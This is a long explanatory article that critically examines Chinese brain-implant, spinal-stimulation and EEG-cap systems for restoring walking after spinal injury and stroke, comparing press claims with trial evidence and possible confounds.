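When Lin returned to Zhongshan Hospital at the end of February, he had normal feeling on both sides of his body down to a lower spinal segment than before. His feet felt warm, tingled and sweated. He could feel his leg muscles tighten when he stood, and he was beginning to have some sensation from his bladder and bowel.

The university's newspaper does not report how many segments the boundary of normal feeling moved. Ordinary variation between examinations could explain a change of one segment, but would not easily explain a change of four or five. The new bladder and bowel sensation may matter more to Lin's daily life than walking a few metres. Respondents in the American survey of attitudes to implants were most attracted by bladder and bowel control, but being able to feel a full bladder does not mean being able to control it.

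Sweating returned to some degree in all of the first three patients. People with spinal injuries often stop sweating in their legs, but Lin's feet had started to sweat so heavily that he was embarrassed when the researchers asked him to take off his shoes for a test. Jia told 海峡都市报 that this suggests some remodelling of the nervous system. A simpler possibility is that the stimulation pulses activate the nerves that control sweating in the legs without any signal from the brain. Those nerves leave the spinal cord in the lower chest and upper lumbar segments, close to where a stimulating paddle usually lies.

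A more important claim for walking is that Lin could control some paralysed muscles without stimulation less than two weeks after surgery, which would be device-off recovery. According to the university's newspaper, such an effect appeared after about six months in the Swiss trial. But the newspaper does not name Lin's muscles or report their strength, so Lin might have managed only a flicker at the hip or lifted a whole leg. The Lausanne participant walked ten metres on crutches with the stimulation off, which is a much larger result than voluntary control of unnamed muscles.

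The newspaper also treats a patient's ability to raise the foot at the ankle as confirmation that the implant had rebuilt the pathway from the brain. That conclusion is too strong, because the system was running during the movement. Stimulating the relevant nerve root can be enough to lift the foot, and the decoder can supply the timing, so the movement doesn't require a new connection across the injury.

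### Zhao, Wen and Zhou

Zhao, from Hebei province, lifted and extended his badly wasted legs while seated three days after his operation, according to China Daily. When he later stood, he said he wanted his mother to see him. His case suggests that enough muscle to stimulate can remain even after severe wasting, though he too needed the harness to step.

Wen, from Shandong province, progressed fastest. He raised his legs under brain control within an hour of the operation, and by day 7 he was striding between parallel bars in the harness and stepping over obstacles. Lin had needed ten days to take his first steps. Wen may have progressed faster because the team had learned from its first two patients, or because he had more surviving nerve fibres. Nobody outside the team can tell which is more likely without the men's AIS grades.

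An hour is very little time for a patient to wake from the anaesthetic and calibrate a decoder, even one that needs only a few minutes of recordings. Fudan's team may have prepared part of the decoder in advance, using data from earlier patients or recordings made before the surgery, but it has not explained what it did.

Zhou's accident happened in Serbia, and he came to Shanghai for the operation. Chen Liang, a neurosurgeon at Huashan Hospital, reported that the team had successfully switched on Zhou's system, and Fudan University announced that Zhou had moved his legs the day after surgery. According to the university's announcement, he had been paralyzed for two years, the same length of time as Lin. The announcement contains at least one error, since it dates the first three operations to 2024 instead of 2025. The March 2025 reports appeared within days of Zhou's surgery, so they could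 not describe him walking.

Jia also told 海峡都市报 that Lin and Zhao could still step under weak stimulation after the team turned off the brain decoding. The stimulator was still running, so this is not device-off recovery, but it does mean that by March 2025 neither man always needed the decoder to step. Weak pulses may have made the spinal circuits excitable enough to respond to commands that still crossed the injury, or the stimulator may have followed a preset stepping pattern. The first explanation would be much more encouraging for patients, but the newspaper does not specify which kind of stimulation the men received.

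### How walking in a harness became walking independently

Some press reports in March 2025 made much stronger claims about what the men could do. China Daily opened by saying that the surgery had restored their "ability to walk independently". Shi, in *China’s neurotechnology breakthrough challenges Elon Musk’s verdict on paralysed patients*, wrote that the patients "could walk independently within weeks".

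Later in its article, China Daily said that the first three men walked with the support of suspension devices and that the fourth had only just had his operation. It described walking without suspension as the team's ultimate goal, which might take another six months to a year, although the article's first paragraph suggested that the team had already reached it.

Translation probably caused some of the confusion. Chinese accounts use 独立 ("independently") to mean that Lin used his standing frame or walker without another person's help. They use 自主 ("under one's own control") for leg movements that followed his intention. English reports often translate both words as "independently", which readers may take to mean walking without equipment.

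Retellings also tend to omit the equipment. Lin, quoted in China Daily, describes walking more than five metres by his own intention and mentions neither the frame nor the harness. 陈 and 栾, writing in September 2026, mention the frame on day 14 but not the harness. The university's newspaper included both in March 2025. Its version is the most credible because it appeared soon after the event and the university had no obvious reason to understate the result.

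### The Shanghai patients a year later

In the latest follow-up, 陈 and 栾 report that all four men could take steps with assistive aids under brain control during the year after surgery. Some could also control, without stimulation, certain muscles they couldn't control before, which the team is still studying.

Encouragingly, the ability lasted and extended to Zhou, who had no reported steps in March 2025. However, the report does not specify the aids, and a person who steps in an overhead harness has a very different everyday life from one who walks to the shops on crutches. The report also gives no distance or speed for any of the men at one year.

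In a December 2025 interview, Jia asked Fudan University's interviewer whether patients who can walk with weight support two weeks after surgery can "eventually walk without it". Nine months earlier, the team had predicted that this might take six months to a year. If a patient had already managed it, Jia would probably have said so. One or more of the men may have done so in the following months, but the September 2026 report contains no such claim.

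That report also quotes Jia as saying that the four patients could voluntarily control their legs and walk within two weeks, but its summary states only that some of them could step with aids after about two weeks. The summary fits the individual timelines better.

The start-up Wiraxon (神复健行) is turning Fudan's system into a product. In December 2025, the university announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the system a "Breakthrough Therapy Designation". The FDA uses that name for drugs, so the university probably means the separate Breakthrough Devices Program, which covers equipment such as implants. Either designation gives a developer closer contact with the FDA and faster review, but does not mean that the FDA has approved the product or confirmed that it restores walking.

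In March 2025, the university's newspaper expected the hardware to enter clinical use by the end of the year, with patients recruited from around the world. Eighteen months later, the number of patients was still four. The delay may be deliberate. After the fourth operation, Jia told 海峡都市报 that he would rather step back for a while and improve the next version than rush into a large trial. He expected the technology to take five to ten years to become widely available.

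Jia's goal for 2030 is for paralysed people to run 100 metres on their own legs, with or without crutches but without a wheelchair or a robot, even if it takes them ten minutes. That is about 0.17 metres a second, roughly an eighth of an ordinary walking pace. The distance would be harder to achieve than the speed, because it is about 20 times as far as Lin walked on day 14.

Redacción Médica's summary of the October 2026 study in *Med* does not identify the research team, so there is no good reason yet to count any of the men in Fudan's trial among the study's three participants.

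### Zhiping's progress in Beijing

Xinhua's report calls Xuanwu's patient Zhiping, while *脑机接口拓展多元应用场景* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 经济日报 (*Economic Daily*), calls him Zhiming. Both describe a man who received Beinao-1 and a spinal stimulator at Xuanwu about a year earlier, so the two names almost certainly refer to the same person. A road accident had paralysed the lower half of his body, and two and a half years of conventional treatment had not helped.

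After the operation in May 2025, he stayed at the hospital and practised controlling the spinal stimulator and an exoskeleton by imagining movements. His steps in the exoskeleton did not yet show that his own muscles had recovered.

His own movement began to improve within five months. Xinhua reports that his waist and leg muscles grew stronger and he began to control both thighs, lift his lower legs and walk with special braces and crutches. According to the hospital, his injury had changed from complete to incomplete by June 2026.

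If the hospital examined him with his devices off, which Xinhua does not specify, this is a more substantial change than any Fudan has reported with its stimulation off. A change from "complete" to "incomplete" could be as small as a move from grade A to grade B, which requires no new movement. Grade C would be more likely if Zhiping can move his thighs and lower legs with the stimulator off and has feeling in the lowest segments.

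The improvement is more interesting because it came several years after the period when most natural changes of grade occur. Intensive practice may still have contributed.

经济日报 goes further, claiming that his case has completely overturned the medical belief that late, complete injuries are irreversible. Zhang Lei, general manager of Beinao-1's co-developer NeuCyber NeuroTech, made a similar but milder claim to Xinhua. Doctors had reason to question that belief well before the patient's operation, because the early study that Xie and colleagues list had shown some voluntary movement at grade A with spinal stimulation alone.

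The newspaper also reports that he can now look after himself completely in daily life. Many people whose injuries spare their arms can wash, dress and cook from a wheelchair, so without knowing what he could do before the operation, readers cannot tell how much of his independence comes from the new leg movement.

### Is the decoder on when he walks?

Xinhua's article seems inconsistent about whether Zhiping still needs the decoder to walk. Its opening paragraphs say that he is walking "by just imagining the movements in his head", which implies that the decoder is on. A few paragraphs later, it describes him controlling his thighs himself and walking with braces and crutches, which implies that he no longer needs it.

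The most likely explanation is that he walks in two ways. He was training in an upright exoskeleton and following spoken instructions when a reporter from 经济日报 visited Xuanwu's laboratory in spring 2026. This decoder-controlled practice matches the opening of Xinhua's report. Braces hold or guide the joints but normally have no motors, so his muscles have to produce the movement when he walks in them. Neither report suggests that he uses the decoder with the braces.

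It is still unclear whether the spinal stimulator is on when he uses them. It could be sending steady pulses that help his own commands get through while the decoder is off. The newspaper uses the Chinese word 自主 for his leg movements, but this doesn't show whether the stimulator is on, because a person can move a leg under their own control with or without stimulation. He can probably walk without the decoder, but it is too early to say that he can walk without an implant.

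The hospital could answer the question by filming him walking the same distance with everything off, with only the stimulator on, and with both the stimulator and decoder on. Reporting the time, the braces and crutches he used, and any help from another person would also help. Neither article gives a distance or speed for any of his walking.

### The missing participants and other Beinao-1 patients

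DecenTrialz, which republishes trial records, and Clinical Trials Finder both list Xuanwu's three-person trial as recruiting. Neither Xinhua nor 经济日报 mentions a second person at Xuanwu who has received the combined system. The other two places may still be empty, or the hospital may be waiting to announce the results.

A remark by Luo Minmin, the director of the institute behind Beinao-1, suggests that more patients may be walking. *Brain-computer interface enables mind over matter* (Yang, 2026) quotes Luo as saying that people with the implant can control an exoskeleton, "so some of our patients can start walking". Luo did not name the patients or say how many there were. Walking in an exoskeleton is also much easier to achieve than the walking with braces reported for Zhiping.

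Most of the known results with Beinao-1 concern abilities other than walking. Yang describes Xiao Rui, a 31-year-old with paralysed arms and legs who used the implant to pour water with a robotic arm five days after surgery. A year later, he could pick up a strawberry and eat it with his own hand. At Beijing Tiantan Hospital, a stroke patient with paralysis on one side began training with the implant within a week of surgery. The decoded signals trigger electrical stimulation of the muscles that move the hand. The total number of people with Beinao-1 is therefore a poor guide to how many are learning to walk.

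### Other Chinese start-ups

NeuroXess, a company in Shanghai, is sometimes mentioned alongside the walking projects because of a photograph in China Daily's *NeuroXess eyes mass BCI production with new unit coming online in H2*. The caption describes a patient using a "thought-controlled exoskeleton" as he shakes hands with the company's founder, Tao Hu, but does not specify whether the exoskeleton moves the arms or the legs. The patient may be using an arm or hand device to shake hands, or he could have paralysed legs and not need help with the handshake.

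The results in the article do not involve walking, so there is no good evidence that NeuroXess has restored anyone's ability to walk, though it may be working on it. The company's first patient with a fully implanted system received it in late 2025 and learned to browse the web and play games. By early 2026 he was also shopping online and writing calligraphy through the interface. Other participants used NeuroXess implants to produce speech or text.

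Tao plans to include a rehabilitation centre in the company's new factory in Jiangxi province, with imitation streets, underground stations, cafés and shops. People learning to walk could practise there with distractions and obstacles that a hospital gym lacks. Tao also told China Daily that AI models are making decoders easier to transfer between patients, so each person needs less calibration. He gave no figures for this, and his examples came from speech and computer control.

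StairMed, another Shanghai company, has also concentrated on computer control. *China's implantable BCI tech helps quadriplegic patients return to work* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that three people with paralysed arms and legs can move a cursor with its implants and that commands take less than 50 milliseconds. That delay cannot be compared directly with the time between an intention and a step, which includes the time the muscles take to respond and the leg takes to move. This leaves Wiraxon and NeuCyber as the two Chinese companies with identified patients who have used a brain implant to walk.

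### A patient who walks with only a spinal implant

One patient in China regained the ability to walk with a spinal implant and no reported brain implant. Zhejiang University's *Once paralyzed, 61-year-old man walks again thanks to ZJU’s innovative spinal implant* (2025) describes Mr Jin, who fractured his spine in a fall in October 2024. Doctors diagnosed complete paraplegia, and his legs were still motionless after four months of rehabilitation. By June 2025 he could turn corners, climb stairs, walk down slopes and change his pace. His device is a closed-loop spinal interface, which adjusts the stimulation in response to measurements from the body.

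As reported, this is a better result than any of the five brain-implant patients has achieved. But Mr Jin's injury was only eight months old when the university announced his recovery, so he was still in the period when natural improvement is common. His injury may also have been milder than the announcement suggests. *闭环脊髓神经接口联合康复训练治疗不完全性脊髓损伤患者一例*, a 2026 case report by 冯, 朱 and colleagues from the same university and hospital, describes one patient with the same kind of implant and a chest-level injury classed as incomplete. If that patient is Mr Jin, as seems likely, his chances of walking again without an implant were considerably better than "complete paraplegia" implies.

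## Walking training with electrode caps and no surgery

Chinese hospitals also use EEG caps to control leg-training machines for people who have had strokes, brain surgery or spinal injuries. Tao (2026), in *China's brain-computer interface industry*, gives government-guided prices of about 960 yuan ($135) for fitting a non-invasive interface and 6,000 to 6,600 yuan for implanting one. Patients wear the cap only during sessions, so the training is worthwhile mainly if it improves their movement when the cap is off.

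### What happens in a session

A therapist first fits the cap, usually with gel or salt water under the electrodes to improve contact with the skin. The patient then calibrates the decoder by alternately resting and imagining a movement.

Patients then train through motor imagery, picturing the movement or imagining how it would feel. *A lower-limb motor imagery BCI using virtual reality and novel calibration strategy* notes that people with severe impairments often struggle to imagine the feeling, and some teams use virtual reality to help them.

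When the decoder detects the imagined movement, a machine moves the legs. In the system made by the Wuhan company Yiruide, an exoskeleton starts once the signal stays above a threshold, such as 70%, and then guides the legs through a walking pattern. The patient gets feedback by seeing and feeling the legs move.

Many systems use pedals instead of an exoskeleton. In *Effects of visually induced motor imagery-based brain-computer interface training on motor function* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), patients at a hospital in Qingdao wore a 30-channel cap and headphones and played a cycling game. They imagined pedalling without pushing. A stronger brain signal turned the pedals faster and sped up the cyclist on the screen. Each session included 15 minutes of this training and 30 minutes of conventional rehabilitation.

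### Why leg signals blur at the scalp

Signals from the cortex spread out as they pass through fluid, skull and skin, so each electrode on a cap picks up a mixture from a wide area. This is a greater problem for the legs than for the hands. The two hand areas are several centimetres apart on the brain's outer surface, so electrodes placed over them can often separate left-hand from right-hand signals. The leg areas largely face each other across the narrow cleft between the two halves of the brain, so an electrode on top of the head records both. Many neurons in the leg areas also point sideways instead of up towards the scalp, so activity in one area may appear stronger on the opposite side of the head.

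Bai (2026), in *Application of motor imagery brain-computer interface training based on electroencephalogram*, lists two of the method's main limitations: some people cannot control such an interface at all, and leg movements are hard to decode. The second fits the trouble Toni and colleagues had in telling left from right.

Electrode-cap systems for walking training tend to give the user a single command, which may start an exoskeleton or set the speed of pedals. The machine's own program controls the rest of the movement.

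EEG can provide more commands if the signals don't have to come from the brain's leg areas. *Neuro-motor controlled wearable augmentations* describes an exoskeleton with five lights that flickered at different rates. The wearer looked at one of them to walk forward, turn left, turn right, sit or stand, and the decoder identified the flicker rate from activity in the visual part of the brain with 91% accuracy. This may be a good way to steer, but it is a poor way to retrain the brain's movement areas because looking at a light does not exercise them.

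### The patient in Wuhan

Yiruide's best-known patient is a 36-year-old woman surnamed Hu, whose left side was limp and paralysed after surgery for a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. She trained at Zhongnan Hospital by imagining herself lifting her legs and stepping forward. Citing local media, Zhang (2026) reports in *Wuhan-developed non-invasive BCI platform helps brain tumor patient regain walking ability* that she could walk and climb stairs without help after less than a month.

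If that description is accurate, she achieved device-off recovery and did better than any of the five men with brain and spinal implants. But her spinal cord was intact, and she had recently had brain surgery. A meningioma usually presses on the brain without invading it, and weakness after its removal may come partly from swelling or bruising that clears over the following weeks. Some patients recover quickly with ordinary physiotherapy. The article does not give the date of her surgery or the strength of her leg when training began, so readers cannot judge how quickly she would have improved without the training.

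A useful comparison patient would have similar weakness, the same time since surgery and the same hours of physiotherapy, but no decoder. Because two people rarely have identical brain damage, a randomly assigned comparison group would be much better.

Zhang Xin, head of the hospital's neurological rehabilitation department, said that the system had cut recovery time by more than half. The hospital had introduced it only in May 2026, less than eight weeks before the article appeared, and had treated nearly ten people, mainly with paralysis on one side of the body, spinal injuries or neurological problems after surgery. Results from so few people over so short a time can't support this claim, particularly without a comparison group.

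Yiruide also claims that its decoder identifies a patient's intention with up to 97% accuracy. "Up to" suggests that this is the best result, not the average, and the company does not say how many intentions the decoder chooses between or how often it produces false starts. Even a perfect decoder could be useless as a treatment if moving the legs at the right moment did not help the brain recover.

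A single failure would be no better as evidence than Hu's success. For example, a patient who left a 15-day course on day 13 with no visible change might still have improved later, or might have been worse without the training. But trials have to count people who stop early. In one Chinese study of EEG-controlled pedalling, 12 stroke patients enrolled and nine finished, and an average based on those nine may overstate the treatment's benefit.

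### Xi'an Zhentai's exoskeleton

Xi'an Zhentai also makes a system that combines an EEG cap with an exoskeleton and is intended for people with spinal injuries or paralysis on one side. At a 2026 conference, a reporter whose article appeared on 环球网 put on both, closed their eyes and imagined walking, and the mechanical legs began to walk. The company's technicians said their algorithm had a response rate above 90% and a delay in the millisecond range.

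A response rate presumably means the share of attempts that make the machine move. It does not count false starts, so an exoskeleton that walked all the time would score 100%. A response time of "milliseconds" could mean 20 or 900, which would feel very different to the wearer. The demonstration shows that someone with healthy legs can start the machine, but the article gives no results from patients. *Engineering Neural Interface Materials for Brain–Computer Interfaces* argues that such robots should also be judged on whether patients complete tasks and regain function.

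Zhentai has some clinical evidence for another product, the pedalling machine used in the Qingdao trial. The company's name appears as "ZhenTec" in the paper.

### How pairing intention with movement might help

The usual explanation for any lasting benefit is that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons on both sides are active together. A simple version of this idea, known as Hebbian learning, is

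Δw = η × x × y

Here Δw is the change in a connection's strength, x is the activity arriving through it, y is the activity of the receiving neuron and η is the learning rate. When a patient tries to step, signals travel down any surviving pathways. If the machine moves the leg at that moment, sensory signals from the leg activate some of the same circuits, and both x and y are high. If a therapist moves the leg while the patient isn't trying to step, x is close to zero.

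Some experimental evidence supports linking stimulation or feedback to the patient's intention to move. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of the effects of brain-computer interface*, describe an experiment in which researchers precisely matched electrical stimulation of a limb to that intention. The pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord became more excitable, and leg function improved in people with long-standing strokes. In *Efficacy of brain-computer interface training with motor imagery-contingent feedback* (2025), a study of arm training, wrist strength improved more when feedback depended on the patient's imagined movement than when it did not.

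Many of the leg systems may not achieve this pairing. Guo and colleagues found that only one of nine trials fully reported how well its decoder performed. Several trials triggered the machine with an index of attention or concentration, and the pedals in the Qingdao trial also responded to a measure of the patient's "engagement". A patient could score well by concentrating on the game without imagining any leg movement. Attention also tends to rise and fall over several seconds, which is too slow to mark the start of a step.

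### Controlled trials after stroke

*Effects of brain-computer interface-based rehabilitation on lower limb function* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) pooled 13 randomised trials from China with 582 stroke patients. The main outcome was the leg section of the Fugl-Meyer Assessment, in which an examiner scores reflexes, movement and coordination out of 34. Patients who trained with an interface gained 2.67 points more than those who did not (95% confidence interval 2.31 to 3.03).

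Other reviews give similar figures. Guo and colleagues found a difference of 3.52 points, and *The effect of rehabilitation training based on brain-computer interface on limb function* found 2.59 points across four trials with 144 patients. But the reviews share some trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

A gain of 2.67 points is equivalent to a one-grade improvement on two or three of the assessment's 17 items. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of BCI-based lower limb robots on lower limb function and cognition*, cite six points as the smallest change that matters to patients, but Guo and colleagues consider no threshold well established for the first months after a stroke.

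The effect on walking itself is less clear. Liu and colleagues did not pool any results for walking speed, and the one trial that recorded how far people could walk in six minutes found no significant difference between the groups. The pooled balance score improved by about seven points out of 56. Nine of the 13 trials used pedalling, so they provide little evidence about systems like Yiruide's, which train people upright in an exoskeleton.

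Four of the better-documented trials differ mainly in what the comparison group received. Luo's team used EEG to trigger stimulation of the leg muscles in people who had had a stroke within the previous two weeks (*Effects of motor imagery-based brain-computer interface-controlled electrical stimulation on lower limb function*). The other three trials, all included in the review by Shao and colleagues, tested EEG-controlled pedalling. Yuan, Peng and colleagues ran one of them (*Effect of BCI-Controlled Pedaling Training System with Multiple Modalities of Feedback*), Wan and colleagues added virtual reality, and He and colleagues trained the arms as well.

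| Trial | Patients | Training | Comparison group | Leg score, interface v comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 64 | 2 weeks | Conventional rehabilitation only | 13.5 v 11.0 after training; significant |
| Yuan | 30 | 2 weeks | Rehabilitation without EEG feedback | Gains of 4.5 v 2.1; significant |
| Wan | 30 | 4 weeks | Conventional rehabilitation | Gains of 4.4 v 3.6; not significant |
| He | 48 | 2 weeks | Sham feedback | Gains of 6 v 9 (medians); not significant |

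Luo's interface group had an extra hour of therapy a day, according to *Effectiveness of Neurological Physiotherapy Interventions in Post-stroke Motor Rehabilitation*. The group's improvement could have come from the extra exercise or the muscle stimulation, even if triggering the stimulation with a brain signal made no difference. Extra exercise or stimulation could also explain why Guo and colleagues found larger gains after 12 to 20 hours of interface training than after 2.5 to 10 hours. Liu and colleagues, however, found almost no difference in leg scores between shorter and longer courses.

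In Wan's study, the interface group did improve more than the comparison group on the Timed Up and Go test, which times someone as they stand up, walk three metres, turn round, come back and sit down. The interface group became 12 seconds faster and the comparison group about 5. But the interface group started much slower, at 52 seconds against 40, and was still slower at the end.

The He trial is the most informative about the decoder because its comparison group used similar equipment with sham feedback. Shao and colleagues consider it the only one of the four studies they reviewed that kept participants from knowing which treatment they had. The trial found no advantage in leg scores for the real interface. With 48 patients and two weeks of training, it could have missed a small benefit, but the result is a reason to doubt that decoding explains the gains in the other trials. Liu and colleagues'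 pooled figure does not include this trial.

None of the 13 trials in that figure blinded the patients, and only three blinded the examiners. This could bias the score, which depends partly on the examiner's judgement and the patient's effort. Only four trials were registered in advance, and seven were reported in master's theses.

Motor imagery may also help without a decoder. In *Enhanced motor recovery in stroke patients through dual-modal intervention*, both groups trained on a leg robot, but one added motor imagery and the other added muscle relaxation. After four weeks, the imagery group had gained about 2.5 points more on the leg score and improved more in walking speed. The 2.5-point advantage is nearly the same as in the pooled interface trials. The comparison is rough because the patients differed, but it suggests that much of the benefit could come from imagining the movement.

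Together, the trials are reasonable evidence that adding this kind of training helps leg movement slightly in the weeks after a stroke, but weak evidence that the brain signal has to control the machine for the training to help. Training usually lasted two to four weeks, and Guo and colleagues consider the long-term effect unknown.

### Spinal injuries and the limits of pairing

The evidence after spinal injury is more limited. *Brain-computer interface*, a 2026 update for clinicians, cites a meta-analysis of nine studies with 109 patients in which non-invasive interfaces improved movement by 0.72 standard deviations. It also describes a small hand-training trial that tested pairing more directly. Both groups received electrical stimulation of the hand muscles, but the brain signal triggered it in only one. Strength improved significantly in the seven people in that group but not in the five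 in the comparison group, and the trial was too small to establish that the groups differed.

In the Qingdao trial of leg training, Zhao and colleagues enrolled 12 people with grade B or C injuries, three months to a year after the accident, and 11 completed it. The comparison group wore the same cap and imagined pedalling while a motor turned the pedals at a constant speed. This is a demanding comparison because intention and movement coincided in both groups, and only the patient's control over the speed differed.

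After 20 sessions, the average muscle strength score had risen by 12.5 points out of 100 in the interface group and 5.2 in the comparison group. The score includes the arms, and some participants had neck injuries, so some of the gain may have been in the arms. On a walking scale from 0 to 5, the interface group rose from 0.23 to 1.17 and the comparison group from 0.20 to 0.80. At level 1, a person still needs continuous physical support from someone else.

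The paper reports a significant difference in strength after training (p = 0.036), but its own averages and standard deviations do not support this. A standard t-test of the final scores gives

t = (65.17 − 57.60) / √(28.20²/6 + 20.45²/5) ≈ 0.5

With 11 people, that corresponds to a p-value of about 0.6, which is far from significant. Comparing each person's gain might give a stronger result, but the reported comparison used the scores after training. The final examination took place the day after the last session, so the trial cannot show whether any improvement lasted. Natural recovery was still likely during the trial, and the interface group may have included more people who would have improved anyway.

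The trial admitted no one with a complete injury. Under the Hebbian formula, such people would probably benefit less. If no fibres cross the injury, no signal from the brain reaches the neurons below it, so x and Δw are both zero, however precisely the machine times the movement. Training may still change the brain, but those changes cannot reach the legs. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes rehabilitation with these systems after spinal injury as an attempt to promote recovery within the pathways that the injury has spared. After a stroke, by contrast, the spinal cord is intact and some pathways from the brain usually survive.

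People at grade A who still have a few surviving fibres might respond to this training. *Neuro-motor controlled wearable augmentations* cites an experiment by Donati and colleagues in which eight people with long-standing spinal injuries trained with EEG-controlled systems for a year, and credits the training with a tangible effect on their nerve pathways. But all eight received the training, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the brain signal from the effect of a year of exercise.

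## Testing whether the brain interface caused the recovery

The patients in Shanghai and Beijing received several treatments at once. Fudan's four men had a decoder, spinal stimulation and hours of daily training, and Xuanwu's patient Zhiping also practised in an exoskeleton. A comparison of each man before and after treatment adds all the effects together:

change = stimulation + training + exoskeleton + decoder + natural recovery + measurement error

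A patient's total improvement does not show how much each of the six factors contributed, and some factors may strengthen each other. To isolate the decoder's contribution, researchers have to compare two conditions that differ only in the decoder. This matters to patients because the decoder is the reason for operating on the brain, and they could avoid that operation if stimulation and training work as well without it.

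### What stimulation achieved without a brain implant

Several teams had already used spinal stimulation alone to help people with severe injuries stand or step. The table draws on Xie and colleagues, Gadot and Lu, and *Stimulation parameters*.

| Team | Patients | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisville | Two at grade A, two at grade B | 81 to 278 one-hour sessions for the two who walked | All four stood; both people at grade B walked over ground |
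| Mayo Clinic | One at grade A | 43 weeks, about three sessions a week | Stepped with a walker and help with balance |
| Lausanne, 2018 | One at grade C, two at grade D | About five months | Walked within a week of starting; later regained some movement without stimulation |
| Lausanne, 2022 | Two at grade A, one at grade B | Results on the first day | Stood, stepped, cycled and swam with support |

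The Mayo patient lost the ability to step when the stimulator was off. The three men in Lausanne's 2018 trial had much more function at the start. They could already stand with a walker or crutches, and two could walk ten metres with some assistance, according to the review *Technology-assisted recovery of walking after spinal cord injury*.

The brain-spine interface that Redacción Médica described restored voluntary movement after motor-complete injuries, but patients in Louisville had regained it after similar injuries without a brain implant. Voluntary movement in such patients is therefore not enough to show that a decoder is necessary.

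The amount of training also differs greatly between teams. One Louisville patient needed 278 hours of training to walk, which would take 40 days at the pace of Fudan's patient Lin, although their exercises were different.

Some controlled evidence indicates that stimulation adds to training. Xie and colleagues list a study by Ren in which 11 people who received epidural stimulation and physiotherapy recovered more function than ten who received physiotherapy alone. By contrast, Gadot and Lu describe a trial called eWALK, in which neither the patients nor the examiners knew who was receiving real stimulation. Twelve weeks of stimulation through the skin, combined with walking practice, improved walking no more than practice with sham stimulation. eWALK shows that people in this kind of study can improve for reasons unrelated to the current, but it does not show that implants fail, because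 pulses through the skin are less precise than pulses from an implant.

### A teenager at Xuanwu

The most useful comparison for Zhiping comes from his own hospital. *Spatiotemporal spinal cord stimulation with real-time triggering exoskeleton restores walking capability* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a case report in the *Annals of Clinical and Translational Neurology*, describes a 16-year-old girl who received spinal stimulation and exoskeleton training but no brain implant.

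A car crash a year earlier had injured her spinal cord at T12 and left her at grade A. The muscles that bend the hip and straighten the knee could still produce a flicker of contraction, which scores 1 out of 5. Her other leg muscles scored 0.

Surgeons placed a paddle with the same 5-6-5 layout as Zhiping's over the lower spinal cord. The stimulator ran 24 hours a day, with four hours on settings for movement, 10.5 hours on settings for sensation and 9.5 hours overnight on settings for the bladder and bowel. After two weeks, her hip muscles scored 3 and her knee muscles 2. She could also feel deep pressure at the anus, which moved her to grade B.

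The team then implanted a permanent pulse generator and connected the stimulator to the exoskeleton by radio. In each two-second cycle, a signal from the stimulator triggered the exoskeleton to move a leg, and the girl tried to move the same leg. She trained like this for 30 to 60 minutes a day. After a month, her hip muscles scored 4 and her knee muscles scored 3. She could stand and walk with assistance, and the team regraded her injury as C.

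Like Zhiping, she went from a complete to an incomplete injury, and improved by two reported grades in about two months. She was much younger than most candidates and had a more recent injury, so she may have had a better chance of recovering. Still, her case makes it plausible that Zhiping's stimulator and exoskeleton could have produced much of his improvement without Beinao-1.

Her final grade is less certain than her gain in strength. Without voluntary anal contraction, grade C requires voluntary movement more than three segments below the motor level. The muscles that straighten the knee correspond to L3, which is only three segments below T12. The article reports neither anal contraction nor voluntary movement below L3. It also does not report whether the stimulator was off when the team graded her.

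In an earlier American case, exoskeleton-assisted walking also improved without a decoder. Gorgey, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *The feasibility of using exoskeletal‐assisted walking with epidural stimulation*, trained a person with a complete C7 injury for 24 sessions over 12 weeks. The exoskeleton's assistance during the swing phase fell from 100% to 35%, and the person took 573 steps without assistance, half of the total.

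The exoskeleton alone is less likely to explain such gains. *Hybrid 12-Month Exoskeleton Training with Percutaneous Epidural Stimulation After Spinal Cord Injury* cites a randomised trial in which 60 days of exoskeleton walking did not improve gait or balance in people with incomplete injuries. The paper also describes mixed evidence on whether such training restores muscle control, especially for complete injuries.

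### How often a complete injury improves without treatment

Zhiping could have recovered naturally, though this is less likely than it would be for someone with a recent injury. In Scivoletto and colleagues' review, about 5% of people at grade A a month after injury changed grade over the next eleven months. The yearly rate should be lower in people whose injuries are several years old. Measuring it precisely for people like Zhiping would require a long follow-up of untreated patients with similar injuries.

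Even a low rate can produce an impressive case if enough people take part. If each patient has a probability *r* of improving without treatment, the chance that at least one of *n* patients does so is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 5%, the chance that at least one patient improves is 5% with one patient, 23% with five and 64% with 20. So an improvement in one person is much better evidence if the hospital chose that person in advance than if it picked the best result from a larger group. Xuanwu could show which it did by reporting results for everyone who received the combined system, including anyone who did not improve.

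A mistake in the first examination could also make a patient appear to recover. If the examiner misses faint feeling at the anus, a grade B patient may be graded A, and the result of a later, more careful examination would then look like recovery. Two examinations several weeks apart before surgery would reduce this risk and show whether the patient was already improving.

### Why the decoder might matter

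A decoder lets the patient control when to step. A stimulator on a fixed schedule can keep someone walking, but it can't adjust when the person wants to stop for a door or step over a cable. That control could justify an implant for some people even if their injuries never improved.

The decoder may also make training more effective through Hebbian learning, because its pulses arrive while the patient is trying to move. Preset pulses might arrive when the patient is resting or trying to move the other leg.

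*Brain-spine interface* (Sivan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reviews the animal evidence for this idea. Capogrosso's team showed that decoded brain signals could control spinal stimulation and restore weight-bearing steps in monkeys. In animal experiments by Bonizzato's team, brain-controlled stimulation seemed to improve the recovery of walking more than stimulation that was continuous or unrelated to the animal's intention. This comparison is the most direct support for using a decoder in training, but animals' injuries and spinal circuits differ from people's.

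The closest human comparison involves the arm. Gadot and Lu describe a 2025 study of one person with a motor-complete neck injury who had a brain implant and a stimulator over the cervical cord. Brain-triggered stimulation improved grip strength and object handling more than constant stimulation did. After one session, the pathway from the brain to the spinal cord was also more excitable.

This result is promising, but constant stimulation was an imperfect comparison. Brain-triggered pulses arrive in bursts, so they differ from a constant current in pattern as well as in their link to intention. Bursts at preset times might have worked equally well. The study also measured changes after one session, whereas the walking teams claim recovery over months.

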